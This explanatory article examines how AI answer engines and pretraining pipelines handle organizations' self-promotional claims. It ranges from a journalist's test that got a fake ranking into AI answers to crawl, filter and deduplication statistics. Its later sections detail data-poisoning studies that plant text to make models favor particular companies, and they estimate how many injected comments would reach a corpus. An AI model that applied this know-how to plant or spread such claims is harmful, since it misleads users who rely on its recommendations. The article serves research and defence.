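# Self-promotional web content and how AI models judge which organizations are authoritative

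## Self-published claims and how their credibility can be judged

Self-promotional web content is text in which organizations describe their own standing. For example, a company might call itself the leader in its market, a charity might list the universities it works with, or a clinic might display an award. Such a statement about status, partners or recognition is a self-published claim if the organization wrote it or paid for it. Buyers, journalists and search engines have long had to judge how credible such claims are. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, now have to do the same. People ask them which lawyer, clinic or software to choose, and the models answer largely from web text, some of it written by the providers themselves.

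A page is a first-party source on an organization if the organization controls it, and a third-party source if someone else does. Most ways of judging credibility start from this distinction, although companies blur it by paying for articles on other people's sites.

### Germain's test

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a false claim could get into AI answers. He posted an article on his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. The others on the list were a mix of real colleagues who had agreed to be included and people he had made up. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ*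 (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write.

In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalled that Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Google's version appeared almost word for word in both the Gemini app and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. Claude did not repeat the claim. Newser credits Claude with resisting it, while Gizmodo leaves open the possibility that Claude was just slower to pick up the page. A single test is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

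Germain's page had no competition because hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the test mostly shows what happens when a first-party page is the only source. But Germain also found commercial cases. When asked about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey or the best companies for retirement accounts held in gold, AI tools drew on press releases promoting the companies their answers favored. At least one alleged crime has also involved manipulated AI answers. The FBI says that an Oregon man used doctored AI Overviews to pass as a professional football player, and he and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*).

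Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried the same trick with an article that ranked herself first in a supposed later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still listed Germain as champion. Germain guesses that this was because his BBC story and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC story did so to call it false.

### How a claim reaches a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to compute how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any stretch of text. Developers set these numbers by training the model on a pretraining corpus, which is mostly web text. At each point in the corpus, they compare the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjust the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model has learned grammar, a great deal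 of factual knowledge, and word associations. If "leading" follows a company's name on many pages, the model will tend to give that word a higher probability after the name, whoever wrote the pages. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, and the finished model contains no record of what each page contributed.

Retrieval works differently. Here the system fetches web pages at the moment of the question. It turns the question into one or more searches, selects some of the results and places passages from them in front of the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from this material, usually with links attached. A system that does this is an answer engine; ChatGPT with search and AI Overviews are examples. (Getting pages selected and used at this stage has become a trade of its own, under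 the name of generative engine optimization, or GEO.)

A claim can enter a model's answers through retrieval or training. Retrieval can pick up a claim as soon as the search index contains the page, and the claim can drop out just as fast. Training takes months, and what the model learns from it remains for as long as the model is in use. Germain's article surfaced within a day, so it must have come in through retrieval.

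An answer engine may cite a page by linking to it as a source, mention an organization by naming it in the answer, or recommend the organization as a choice. The model may also believe a claim, which here refers to observable behavior. The model states the claim as fact in its own words, and its answers to related questions agree with it.

An answer engine can cite a page and mention its author without accepting its claims, as the later history of the hot dog ranking shows. When Gizmodo pressed ChatGPT on the subject after the story had spread, ChatGPT linked to Germain's article and named him, but described the information as not real reporting. Google's AI Overview at that point referred to a "misinformation case" involving a technology journalist, without naming him or linking to the article. A company that counts only how often answer engines cite its pages could therefore be counting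 rebuttals, or answers that use its product comparison as a source but recommend a competitor.

### Status, partnership and recognition

Status claims ("leading", "world-class", "trusted") are the most common self-published claims and the hardest to test. No body awards the title of leading provider, and "a leading provider" is so vague that almost no fact could disprove it. The claim becomes testable only when the organization adds a measure, such as "the largest by revenue in Norway in 2025".

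The named partner could confirm or deny a partnership claim, but the wording can cover very different relationships. An organization that says it "works with" a well-known university may run a joint research program with it, have given one guest lecture there, or have sold software to one department. The claim can be literally true in each case, but readers will usually picture the most impressive one.

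Recognition claims, which refer to an award, a certificate or an accreditation, are the easiest to check because the grantor should have a list of recipients. But the grantor needs judging too, since some awards go to anyone who pays the entry fee, and an organization can easily found its own accrediting body.

All of these claims concern standing, which only other people can grant. An organization does control other facts about itself, such as its address, opening hours and current prices. Its own page is normally the best source for these, and distrusting every first-party statement about them would work worse than trusting them all. Google makes the same distinction in its manual for the people who rate its search results, where it notes that a shop's own profile page can be the authoritative source for what is on sale now. Staff numbers and customers served fall between the two kinds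 of claim, because the organization knows them better than anyone but also has a motive to inflate them.

### What a single claim is worth as evidence

How much a claim should move a reader depends on how much more often organizations make it when it is true than when it is false. The measure for this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the claim equal the odds before reading it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however confident the wording.

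A firm's claim to be "award-winning" is weak evidence that it has won a serious award if many firms without one also make the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 firms in a trade have won a serious award, and that 90% of these winners and 60% of the other firms call themselves award-winning. (A few of the others are lying, and the rest have some minor prize in mind.) The claim then comes from 90 winners and 540 other firms, so it raises the probability that a firm is a real winner from 10% to only about 14%. The absence of the claim is more informative. Only 10 winners and 360 other firms leave the phrase out, so a firm that does not use it has a probability below 3% of being a winner.

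The result changes if the firm names the prize, the year and the body that awarded it. If 80% of winners do this but only 2% of non-winners do, because anyone could look it up, the ratio is 40 and the same 10% starting probability rises to about 82%. Nearly all of the change comes from the ratio's denominator, which is the share of non-winners who make the claim. False claims are rare where exposure is likely and damaging. A stated address is very credible for the same reason, since a shop that publishes the wrong one loses its customers.

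It follows that the ratio is not a fixed property of a phrase. It depends on somebody checking. If assistants repeat "award-winning" without looking it up, the phrase brings the same benefit to winners and to everyone else, more firms will adopt it, and its ratio will sink toward 1. (With several pages the ratios multiply only if the pages are independent of one another, which copies of a press release are not.)

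### How earlier judges discounted self-description

Search engines met this problem in the 1990s, when a page could rise in the results simply by repeating the right words. The most influential answer was to look at what other pages did. *PageRank*, the method with which Google began, scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves score well. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares it to an idealized surfer who wanders the web at random, and a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there:

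PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over all pages q that link to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. The formula does not use what an organization writes about itself. A page's words still help to decide whether it fits a query, but its importance is calculated from links.

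Jon Kleinberg's method for finding "authoritative sources", from the same years, gives each page two scores, one for how well it links to good authorities (its hub score) and one for how well good hubs link to it (its authority score). The method repeatedly recalculates the hub scores from the authority scores and vice versa until they settle. Kleinberg relied on links partly because authoritative pages often don't use the terms people search for. For example, a carmaker's home page may not contain the words "automobile manufacturer".

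Links are only slightly harder to fake than favorable descriptions. If someone sets up 100 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the same target page, the PageRank formula gives each of them the minimum score, (1 − d)/N. With d = 0.85, the target receives 86 times that minimum. If the target links back to those 100 pages and nowhere else, they return part of its score to it, which raises its total to about 310 times the minimum. Spammers built many such networks, known as link farms.

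In 2004, Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford and Jan Pedersen of Yahoo proposed a fix called TrustRank. Human reviewers pick a small set of reputable pages, and only these pages receive a starting score. Trust then spreads from them along links, weakening with each step. The link farm's hundred pages start with a score of zero, so they have none to pass on. The owner can raise their scores only by getting a link from a page that trust already reaches, for instance by buying one.

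Links from other people don't always reflect a considered judgment, either. *Manipulating search engine algorithms* (2007) investigates "Google bombs", in which members of the public linked to a chosen page to raise its ranking for a given query. Because the clickable text of a link also affects ranking, they could associate a page with a phrase its owner had never used. A basic link-counting scheme also counts a link the same whether its author admires the target or is mocking it. Germain explains his victory over Notopoulos similarly, saying that coverage debunking the ranking may have strengthened it.

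Alongside its automatic ranking, Google employs about 16,000 human raters through outside contractors. Its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Google, 2025) allow raters to begin with what a site's owners write about themselves, but require them to research the site's reputation elsewhere and to "trust the independent sources" where the two disagree. For IBM, the guidelines give the search [ibm -site:ibm.com], which returns pages about IBM but excludes IBM's own. Official social media accounts do not count as independent. Raters must treat customer reviews with caution, because the owner, or someone the owner hired, may have written them.

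Small organizations are a sensible exception. Many local businesses have almost no presence on the web, and Google tells raters to treat a lack of reputation information about them as neither good nor bad. A lack of third-party coverage is very weak evidence against a village bakery, even though it is strong evidence against a firm that calls itself a world leader.

The manual does not describe how Google's ranking works. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single rating changes a page's ranking. Google pools the ratings to test changes to its systems and, according to court records, uses some of them as training data. The September 2025 edition, still current in October 2026, also added examples for rating AI Overviews. Five months after that edition appeared, AI Overviews presented Germain's ranking as fact, so in that case Google's answer engine did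 not apply the sound principle in the manual.

The best evidence on how skilled people judge self-description comes from *Lateral Reading* (2017). Wineburg and McGrew watched 45 people think aloud while evaluating live websites. The participants were 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year Stanford students. All could leave the site and search the web.

In one task, the participants compared articles on bullying from two medical bodies with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's main journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, they examined minimumwage.com, which presents itself as a project of a nonprofit research organization, the Employment Policies Institute. Berman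 and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both. The remaining task was to find out who paid the legal costs of nine students in a lawsuit over teacher tenure.

| Task and measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (0 to 2 points) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging the Academy's site (0 to 2 points) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
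| Identifying who is behind minimumwage.com (0 to 4 points, before any hint) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the Employment Policies Institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4 points) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact checker rated the Academy the more reliable of the two medical bodies. Half of the historians would not choose, and 60% of the students preferred the College, the splinter group. The College's official-sounding name, logo, .org address and list of references misled them, and seven of the ten historians remarked on the references. An impostor can produce each of these features as easily as a genuine medical society can, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. The fact checkers hardly looked at them. On average they left the College's page after 32 seconds and opened new browser tabs to see what others had written about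 the organization, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact checker read the Employment Policies Institute's account of itself and remarked, "This is profoundly not helpful." She took about two minutes to establish, from a watchdog site and a radio report, that the institute's staff worked for the PR firm.

Lateral reading was not always faster. In the lawsuit task, the students found the funder's name fastest, in 1 minute 42 seconds compared with 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact checkers. But the students often took the name from a partisan site and stopped there, while the fact checkers chose news reports and looked for a second source. The samples are small, and Wineburg and McGrew note that the time limits and the presence of an observer made the setting artificial, and that other websites might have given different results. Still, these limitations do not easily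 explain the gap on the medical sites between a perfect average and averages of 0.7 and 0.16.

Leaving a site to check its credibility is also not enough if the search results come from the organization behind it. One historian searched for minimumwage.com without quotation marks and got a full page of results from the organization she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got another such page, and went back to the site to read its research section.

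## How an organization's own pages enter pretraining data

Developers start from hundreds of billions of web documents and use software, not lateral reading, to decide which to keep for pretraining. Most of this software assesses how a page is written, and hardly any of it checks who wrote the page or whether its claims are true. To see how this process handles a self-published claim, suppose a small pump manufacturer publishes an "About us" page on which it calls itself a leading supplier, names a university as its partner and shows the badge of an industry award.

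One of the best-documented pipelines is that of *Olmo 3* (2025), a language model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data and tools. Its developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on about 3.15 billion of them, or one in 80. (The larger number counts a page again each time a crawler fetched it.)

### Getting crawled

Common Crawl is a foundation that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), it supplied 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3 and all of the documents in the open corpora FineWeb and DCLM.

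Common Crawl knows of far more pages than it fetches. Answering a question from Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, its engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that the crawler collects addresses from links and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. It then takes a sample from each domain (a registered site name, such as example.com). As Nagel told Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, the size of the sample depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, which measures how close the domain is to all others in the network of links. In its standard form, the score of domain x is

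H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. One link from a well-connected domain can raise the score more than many links from obscure domains. Suppose the pump maker's only link comes from a trade association, and 1,000 other domains link to the association. The association adds 1 to the score and each of the 1,000 adds 1/2, for a total of 501. A competitor with links from 100 domains that have no incoming links themselves scores 100.

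As with PageRank, the firm's description of itself doesn't affect the score. But here a high rank gets more of the firm's own pages into the archive. The crawler can miss pages from low-ranked domains because it skips addresses that score below a threshold and stops at a maximum number per domain, according to the mailing-list thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Another thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, adds that the crawler samples sitemap links only for "important" domains. However, Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because it obeys sites' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.

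Marketers have noticed these rankings. In a blog post, Common Crawl quotes a marketer who wondered why AI systems recommend certain domains so often, and says the answer was in its link data. That claim is too strong, because well-linked organizations are also better known and more people write about them, which could explain the recommendations too.

Sites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that restrictions rose sharply from mid-2023, right after OpenAI and Google introduced named crawler agents for AI. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most visited sites and found that politically charged terms are overrepresented in the text that remains available. The restrictions could also increase the share of training data in which organizations describe themselves,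 because a newspaper that sells its articles has a reason to block AI crawlers and a pump manufacturer looking for customers does not. This is an inference, as neither study measured the effect for organizations' own pages.

### Text extraction and simple rules

Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Developers then use a program to extract the main text and remove menus and other boilerplate. When a pump maker shows an award as an image badge, the award reaches the training text only if the page also mentions it in words. The same is true of a row of partner logos.

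Dataset builders then apply rules that remove pages for being too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured how such filters affect different kinds of publishers. They tested ten filters on a random page from each of 10.3 million websites with an "About" page, 7.7 million of them run by organizations. Organizations did slightly worse than individuals, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they can afford editors. Rules first written for DeepMind's Gopher model removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and they had fewer of the common English words, such as "the" and "that", that the rules require.

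The differences between trades were much larger. The same rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 40% from online stores, but only about 20% from law, insurance and financial firms. Many of the shop pages were lists of products and specifications that probably relied on pictures. Promotional text in full sentences passes much more easily, and law firms and financial advisers write about themselves that way. The pump maker would probably fall into a group of sites about products and quality, which lost 37% of its pages.

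Developers of English-language models also remove pages that a classifier does not recognize as English. This can hurt organizations that do write in English. One of the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, while in other cases the names of products, people and places caused classification errors.

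### Copies and press releases

The pump maker may also announce its award in a press release. Distribution services send these to news sites, many of which reprint them unchanged. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) gathered up to 537,413 releases, dated January 2022 to September 2024, from three services: PR Newswire, PRWeb and Newswire. PRWeb focuses on online distribution and search optimization, so some of its customers write for search engines as much as for journalists.

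How much a reprinted release counts in training depends on deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, most developers use a method called MinHash, which *LSHBloom* (2024) reports was also part of the pipelines for GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3. It compares the overlapping five-word sequences in two documents. If s is the share of sequences that they have in common, a single fingerprint computed from each document will match with probability s. The developers of *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compute 112 fingerprints per document, sort them into 14 groups of eight, and treat two documents as copies if all eight match in at least one group:

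P(treated as copies) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability that deduplication matches two documents with similarity s is 98.8% for s = 0.85 and 77% for s = 0.75, but only about 5% for s = 0.5. Deduplication will almost always identify a release with a new headline and footer as a duplicate. An article that shares only half of its five-word sequences with the release will nearly always count as a separate document, even if it makes the same claims.

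Developers handle copies differently. The *Olmo 3* team removed exact copies across all snapshots, then searched for near-copies separately in each of 32 parts of the data. If the pump maker's release ran on 200 news sites with small differences, one version could remain in each part. The team kept the most recently crawled version in each group of near-copies, which may well be on a newspaper's site, so the company's own text can enter the corpus from a third-party address.

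Other corpora keep more repetition. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) deduplicated each of 89 snapshots separately, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. FineWeb has the same weakness, according to *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which selected FineWeb's pages about manufacturing, the pump maker's field, and removed about 80% of them because they were copies or had nearly the same meaning as other pages.

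Some developers give copied text more weight, on the theory that people copy what is worth reading. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an earlier scheme in which a document with 101 to 1,000 copies appears eight times in training, and one with more than 1,000 copies appears ten times. Under that scheme, the release on 200 sites would count eight times. FineWeb2's own method gives a document extra weight only if its quality filters seldom remove documents with that many copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, also favors widely copied documents but caps the weight of very large groups as likely spam or boilerplate. The cap wouldn't affect a release with 200 copies if it applies only to much larger groups. The copies are poor evidence of the release's quality anyway, because the firm paid for the distribution.

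### Quality classifiers

After deduplication, developers usually score each remaining page with a quality classifier, a small model trained to recognize text that meets some standard of quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) show how two widely used classifiers affect promotional pages. They sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus, already filtered with simple rules and deduplicated, into 24 formats. They then used each classifier to select the 30 billion tokens it scored highest. The table gives the share of tokens in several formats before and after selection.

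| Format | Before | After FineWeb-Edu classifier | After DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations' "About" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organizations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| List articles, such as "top 10" lists | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Neutral articles from reputable or moderated sites | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

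Organizations' "About" pages, product pages and news together make up 16.6% of the text before selection. Their share falls to 8.1% after selection with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 3.7% with DCLM's. Each classifier keeps 15% of all text, but FineWeb-Edu's keeps roughly 12% of the text on "About" pages and DCLM's less than 3%.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts how a larger model would rate a page's educational value, and a sober company history can score well. DCLM's classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. An "About" page rarely reads like an answer to a question, but pages of frequently asked questions do, and the DCLM classifier more than doubled their share. Our pump maker might have a better chance of passing the DCLM classifier if it presented its claims as questions and answers.

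The percentages are approximate because a small model assigned the formats. Wettig and colleagues wrote in the annotating model's instructions that an "About" page can look like a neutral article but "is not verified and may contain self-promotion". Some polished self-descriptions may still be in the table's last row.

Classifiers trained to other standards score pages differently. When Lucy and colleagues used a classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia-like text to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed 22% of pages from cleaning services and 16% of those from digital marketing firms. *Olmo 3* compares pages only with others on the same topic, which should help the pump maker, because its pages are ranked against other industrial pages rather than encyclopedias. *Olmo 3* also repeats high-scoring pages. In the paper's example, the top 5% of pages in a topic appear seven times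 in training and the bottom 40% are left out.

None of these classifiers measures promotion directly. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label 18 properties of a page, including commercial bias on a five-step scale. They labeled samples from Nemotron-CC, a corpus sorted into five quality tiers, and found pages with heavy commercial bias or pure marketing even in the "high" tier. A page can be well written, informative and promotional at once, and a single quality score doesn't show that it is promotional. Idahl and colleagues checked their labels against another model's judgments rather than people's, and had not yet tested whether filtering by these labels produces better language models.

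Filters for pretraining data also let through large amounts of self-interested text from governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb corpora, which had already been filtered.

### Rewriting into synthetic text

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style and train on the result. To test which kinds of planted text survive this, Graf and colleagues inserted text into pages that had passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting removed nearly all of the artificial-looking text, such as strings of random characters, which survived in 1.2% of documents. But claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3%.

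Self-published claims are ordinary prose of the same kind, so most of them would probably survive as well. Rewriting may also make them more credible. If the pump maker writes "we are proud to be the leading supplier", a Wikipedia-style paraphrase could turn this into "the company is a leading supplier". This keeps the claim but removes the first person and the boastful tone, which might have alerted a reader or triggered a filter.

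### The odds for a comment on someone else's page

Graf and colleagues also estimated the chance that a planted text makes it through the main pipeline, which they call the inclusion probability. They studied comments posted on other people's websites, where an outsider can add text without the owner's help. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

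To estimate how often web pages accept outside text, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in copies of these pages with planted questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, and ran the extraction program. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases.

For the third probability, they used the Olmo 3 filters. The simple rules passed 28.8% of pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which gives 5.5% overall. Deduplication made no difference. The result is

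0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but 0.13% is the figure that follows from the measurements.

This probability is for a web page picked at random, including the 96.6% without comments. To get 250 planted documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. But only about 6,300 of these would accept a comment, so the attacker would have to post far less than the larger number suggests. (Graf and colleagues chose 250 because earlier research had planted hidden triggers in models with that many documents.)

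The 3.4% may be too high. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% allowed posting without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also have bot defenses that do not appear in the saved page. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues posted no comments on them and tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform.

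Automated ads failed as a way into pretraining data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl's saved pages and found no text ads. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text the crawler could not read, and the little readable text did not come from advertisers. The result does not apply to sponsored articles and other ads that a site's owner places directly on the page, because the test left them out and they can be part of the ordinary page text.

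### The odds for the organization's own page

The pump maker doesn't need anyone's permission to publish on its own site, so the factor of 0.034 becomes 1. In its place comes the chance that Common Crawl fetches the page. Graf and colleagues could leave this out because they sampled pages that the crawler had already fetched. For an organization's own page, the formula is

P(included) = P(crawled) × P(captured | crawled) × P(not filtered | captured)

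At the survival rates for comments, a crawled page would have about a 4% chance of surviving (0.719 × 0.055), 30 times the figure for a random page in the comment study. The chance for an organization's own page is probably different. The language filters passed only 40.4% of comment pages because the web is multilingual, but a page in plain English should nearly always pass, which alone would raise the 4% to about 10%. The main text of an "About" page should also survive extraction more often than a comment does. The quality classifier could lower the chance, since DCLM's classifier cut the share of "About" pages to less than a fifth of its previous level.

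The owner can also adapt the whole page to the filters. The pump maker controls every word of its page and could run the same public filters on each draft before publishing. Graf and colleagues did not test this. They had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and survival did not improve significantly. The filters score whole documents, so a short comment has little effect on the score.

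The pump maker can also repeat the claim on many pages. If it appears on 50 crawled pages and each has a 4% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. The real figure would be lower, because pages on one site resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together. The number of pages the crawler fetches again depends on the domain's rank.

All of these figures come from open pipelines, and the inclusion probability comes from only one. The leading laboratories may crawl different pages and filter them differently. Lucy and colleagues found that prominent commercial models often lack the documentation needed to study this. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which compared crawler restrictions on reputable and unreliable news sites, could not determine which sites were in proprietary training sets. The pump maker can check Common Crawl's public index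 to see which of its pages the crawler fetched, but it has no comparable way to find out which ones OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept.

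## How repeated claims in training data change a model's view of an organization

If some of the pump maker's pages pass the filters and enter the training corpus, their effect on the model depends on how often the corpus repeats the claim and what else it contains about the company.

### From repeated sentences to a preference

Each training step makes the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. The model calculates its probabilities from a score for every token in its vocabulary:

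p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens v. A small training step raises the score of the actual next token in proportion to 1 − p(w), so the increase is larger when the model didn't expect that token. The step lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If the model gives "leading" a probability of 2% after a company's name, one more page with that wording raises the word's score almost ten times as much as it would at 90%.

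The pushes balance when the model's probability for each word equals the share of cases in which that word follows in the corpus. A model's view of a little-documented organization should therefore be easier to change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corpus has 20 sentences describing the pump maker and 5 of them call it a leading firm, so the balance point is 25%. Adding 100 more sentences with the phrase raises the balance point to 105 out of 120, or 87.5%. For a famous manufacturer with a million sentences and the same 25%, another 100 would make no visible difference, and reaching 87.5% would take five million.

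A real model uses the same parameters (its adjustable numbers) for all text rather than keeping a separate tally for each company, so training on other pages can undo what it learned from one. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this by resuming the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and inserting descriptions of invented entities, such as a government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a description, the probability it gave to the facts in it jumped within a few steps, then fell back as training continued on other text. This forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then slower. When the model trained on the same description ten times, 100 steps apart, the gains added up.

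Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were at similar levels. This suggests that a press release reprinted word for word has little lasting advantage over the same number of rewritten versions. If two exposures are far enough apart, the gain from the first disappears before the second, so the gains don't accumulate. Chang and colleagues use this to explain why models do poorly on rarely mentioned facts.

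### How many repetitions a rare fact needs

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a question correctly more often when more of their pretraining documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. This held for models of up to 176 billion parameters.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the number of exposures exactly. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, an employer and four other facts, and mixed their biographies into a billion tokens of web text. Some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. A small model of about 42 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the learning took place between about 10 and 100 exposures. Lu and Zhang wanted to test a 4-bit number format, which takes less compute. With that format, the model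 needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to recall the same facts.

If each crawled page has a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, as estimated earlier from the comment study, 50 pages on the pump maker's site would supply about two exposures. The company would need about 250 crawled pages for ten, unless trade directories and news sites repeat the claim or the developer trains on the same page several times.

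The number of repetitions needed to learn a claim is probably lower in the much larger models that people use. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a similar effect in models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger ones learned tasks that the researchers had inserted at low frequency. Those were artificial tasks rather than facts about organizations, so they are weak evidence of how often a claim about a company's award must recur. Some minimum still applies, so a model's view of a little-documented organization is easy to change only if the claim recurs often enough for the model to learn it.

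### Training a model to favor one company

Researchers have tested deliberate attempts to change a model's views through its training data, which they call data poisoning. Entity-level poisoning means adding training text to change what a model says about a specific organization, person or product. The poison rate is the share of training tokens that comes from the added text. An honest company that publishes a lot of praise of itself online is doing something similar, regardless of its intent.

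*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that added pretraining text can make a model favor one entity over another. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which they always promoted the wrong answer. For each pair, they generated 50 questions with answers, using 40 for training and 10 for testing. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into assistants with standard methods.

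The finished assistants still tended to favor the promoted products and the false facts. One answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both. Unlike most poisoning attacks, this one needs no special phrase in the user's question, so it can affect anyone who asks about the two products.

A rate of 0.1% means a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus, far more text than almost any organization could produce itself. But Zhang and colleagues may have needed much less for any one product. If all 100 pairs shared the added text in a single model, as the number of models they planned to release suggests, each pair had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. They did not test lower overall rates for product preferences. Their finding that 0.001% is enough concerns a different attack, which makes a model produce gibberish.

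Graf and colleagues also tested lower poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They reused three of the pairs, promoting Boeing over Airbus, Citroen over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favored the first company on grounds such as safety, cost or comfort, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text from the Olmo 3 corpus.

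To score a model, they took each test question and compared two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. They recorded which answer had the higher log-likelihood:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

A score of 50% means the model favors neither company, and 100% means it always favors the promoted one. The table shows each clean model's score, then the gain in percentage points at the lowest and highest poison rates. The "After tuning" results compare the poisoned model with a clean one after both have had the same instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample conversations to make it an assistant.

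| Parameters | Clean score | Gain at 0.001% | After tuning | Gain at 0.1% | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 53.2% | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 53.3% | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 52.1% | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
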